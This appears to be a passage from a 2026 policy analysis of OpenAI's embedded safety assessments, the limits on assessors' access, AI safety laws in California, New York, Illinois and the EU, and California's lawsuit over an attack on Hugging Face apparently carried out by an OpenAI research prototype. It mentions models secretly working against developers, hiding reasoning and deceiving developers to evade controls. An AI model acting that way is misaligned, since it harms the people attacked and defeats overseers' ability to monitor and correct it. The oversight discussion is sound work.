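On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with METR and Apollo, as well as with Transluce, which studies how AI models and agents behave, and Goodfire, which analyses what happens inside models. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* calls the agreements pilots.

| Assessor | What it will examine | Length | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Four months | OpenAI approves which staff it can talk to and can withhold information |
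| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Unknown | Covers one run, with a broader study of monitoring still under negotiation |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks, with a follow-up planned for early 2027 | Cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | Unknown | Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

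These terms fall short of what Altman promised. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, points out that none of the assessors can read the company's internal Slack messages. She also says only two of the four seem to be allowed to talk to employees. "They tell you what you're missing," she says in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), explaining why those conversations matter.

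OpenAI replied that embedded assessments have no agreed standards yet, that it expects to deepen these relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to employees it has not already approved. OpenAI is giving outsiders more access than they had before, without being legally required to. But assessors still have less access than an employee, because they cannot read internal messages and need permission to talk to employees.

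Apollo has better terms for publication than for access. OpenAI may ask it to redact confidential information, but not to remove a finding just because it is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what an employee tells it only if OpenAI formally confirms the statement or Apollo can establish it independently. If an engineer said that managers had ignored an alert, OpenAI could keep the claim out of the report by declining to confirm it, unless Apollo found other evidence. Apollo could at least tell readers that OpenAI had declined and explain how that limited the report's conclusions.

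In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of assessors but objects that none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. This is the most important objection. Apollo might discover that a model can hide its reasoning, and Transluce might find a gap in the alignment tests, but neither project would establish whether staff now stop a run within 30 minutes of a serious alert. METR's broader study of monitoring might come closer, if METR and OpenAI agree on it.

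Assessors also need employees who feel free to talk. In October, OpenAI fired three safety researchers for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were fired over how they communicated with outside evaluators. Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that OpenAI disputed this and said it remained committed to embedding outside assessors. Balesni says his former colleagues are now afraid to speak. Even if OpenAI had good grounds to fire the researchers, that fear would make an assessor's work harder.

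### What the law adds

Embedded evaluators are there only because the company agreed to have them. A law can impose duties on an unwilling company, but most of the new laws depend heavily on frameworks that the companies write themselves.

| Law or agreement | Main duties | Does it check compliance or adequacy? |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026 | Publish a framework, follow it and review it every year; report critical safety incidents within 15 days | Compliance |
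| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | Publish and follow a framework; report safety incidents within 72 hours | Mainly compliance |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Annual audits from 2028 | Probably compliance, unless auditors must also judge the framework |
| EU AI Act and its code of practice, enforceable since 2 August 2026 | Assess and reduce severe risks; give regulators the framework and a safety report on each model | Both |
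| White House accord of 29 September 2026 | Voluntary internal controls and outside assessment | Depends on what the company asks the assessor to do |

SB 53 applies in full to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must explain in their frameworks how they use outside assessors, but the law does not require them to hire any. They must also regularly send the state of California summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. The law prohibits materially false or misleading statements about these risks or about compliance with the framework.

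California's duty to report critical safety incidents is narrow. Theft of model weights or loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or injury. A model deceiving its developer to get around controls counts if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. OpenAI could argue that the Hugging Face attack met neither condition. Developers have 24 hours to tell the authorities about an imminent danger of death or serious injury.

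New York is setting up an office in its Department of Financial Services to oversee developers. The state can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Regulators would learn of an incident much sooner under the 72-hour deadline than under SB 53, though the 72 hours begin only when the company discovers the incident.

Illinois's annual audits should make it harder for a company to neglect its own rules unnoticed. Auditors can judge compliance most easily, because they can check a company's conduct against its written framework. But if an audit covered only compliance, a company with an easy framework could pass every year while a company with stricter rules failed.

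The EU comes closest to checking whether a framework is good enough. The AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce severe risks, whatever their frameworks say. Companies can use the code of practice to show that they comply. Those that sign it agree to have independent evaluators test their riskiest models, unless a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they cannot find a qualified evaluator.

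The European Commission can demand documents, evaluate a model or appoint experts to do so, and order a company to restrict or withdraw the model. It can fine a company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers mainly apply to models on the EU market, so they may not cover a research prototype that a company never sells, such as the one that carried out most of the attack on Hugging Face.

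Six companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, signed the White House accord. OpenAI has cited it as a reason for its embedded assessments, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. But the accord lets companies choose their auditors and is not legally binding, so it puts little pressure on a company that picks a narrow question for a friendly auditor.

### The first lawsuits and investigations

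On 16 November, California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. Its attorney general, Rob Bonta, argues that the company failed to secure and monitor its tests. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports that he accuses OpenAI of creating a public nuisance and violating the state's Unfair Competition Law. He called the attack one of 80 known incidents.

California wants a court to make OpenAI change its practices and give up profits from conduct the state considers risky. It is also seeking better monitoring, secure test environments and $2,500 per violation (Bonk, 2026, *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident*). OpenAI replied that the lawsuit appears to single it out over a problem every major AI lab has identified.

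California can pursue both claims without proving that OpenAI broke its safety framework. The company's published promises still matter, because Bonta argues that its assurances about safety were deceptive. If the court agrees, a company could be liable for a promise that no law required it to make.

The lawsuit could also reveal more than the embedded assessments will. If it goes ahead, California's lawyers, unlike OpenAI's assessors, can demand internal messages and question employees under oath, including those who let the evaluation continue on 27 June. But a lawsuit begins after the harm, may take years, and often ends in a settlement that keeps much of the evidence private.

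The Federal Trade Commission has also opened an industry-wide investigation of AI companies. No regulator appears to have fined a company under SB 53 or the EU's AI Act over the incidents of 2026.

### Who chooses the inspector

*Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that on 30 November Amodei called for legislation to make testing, auditing and embedded evaluators compulsory. In a June essay, he had argued that regulators should treat powerful models like aircraft, that technical testing and auditing should be compulsory, and that the government should block or reverse a release that does not meet high safety standards. Such testing and auditing would check whether the safeguards are adequate as well as whether the company followed its framework.

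Anthropic has also proposed that each large developer be required to hire at least one evaluator with no financial ties to it. To stop companies from picking the most lenient one, evaluators would be rated, and a formal system would assign them to companies (The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*). Accenture would probably not qualify to evaluate Anthropic under the rule on financial ties.

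Someone would still have to pay the evaluators, most of which are small non-profits, and train enough people to do the work. A levy on developers could provide the money without letting each company decide which evaluators to fund. Assigning evaluators would also ease the pressure that METR's investigators described at OpenAI, since a company could no longer respond to an embarrassing report by inviting a different evaluator next time.
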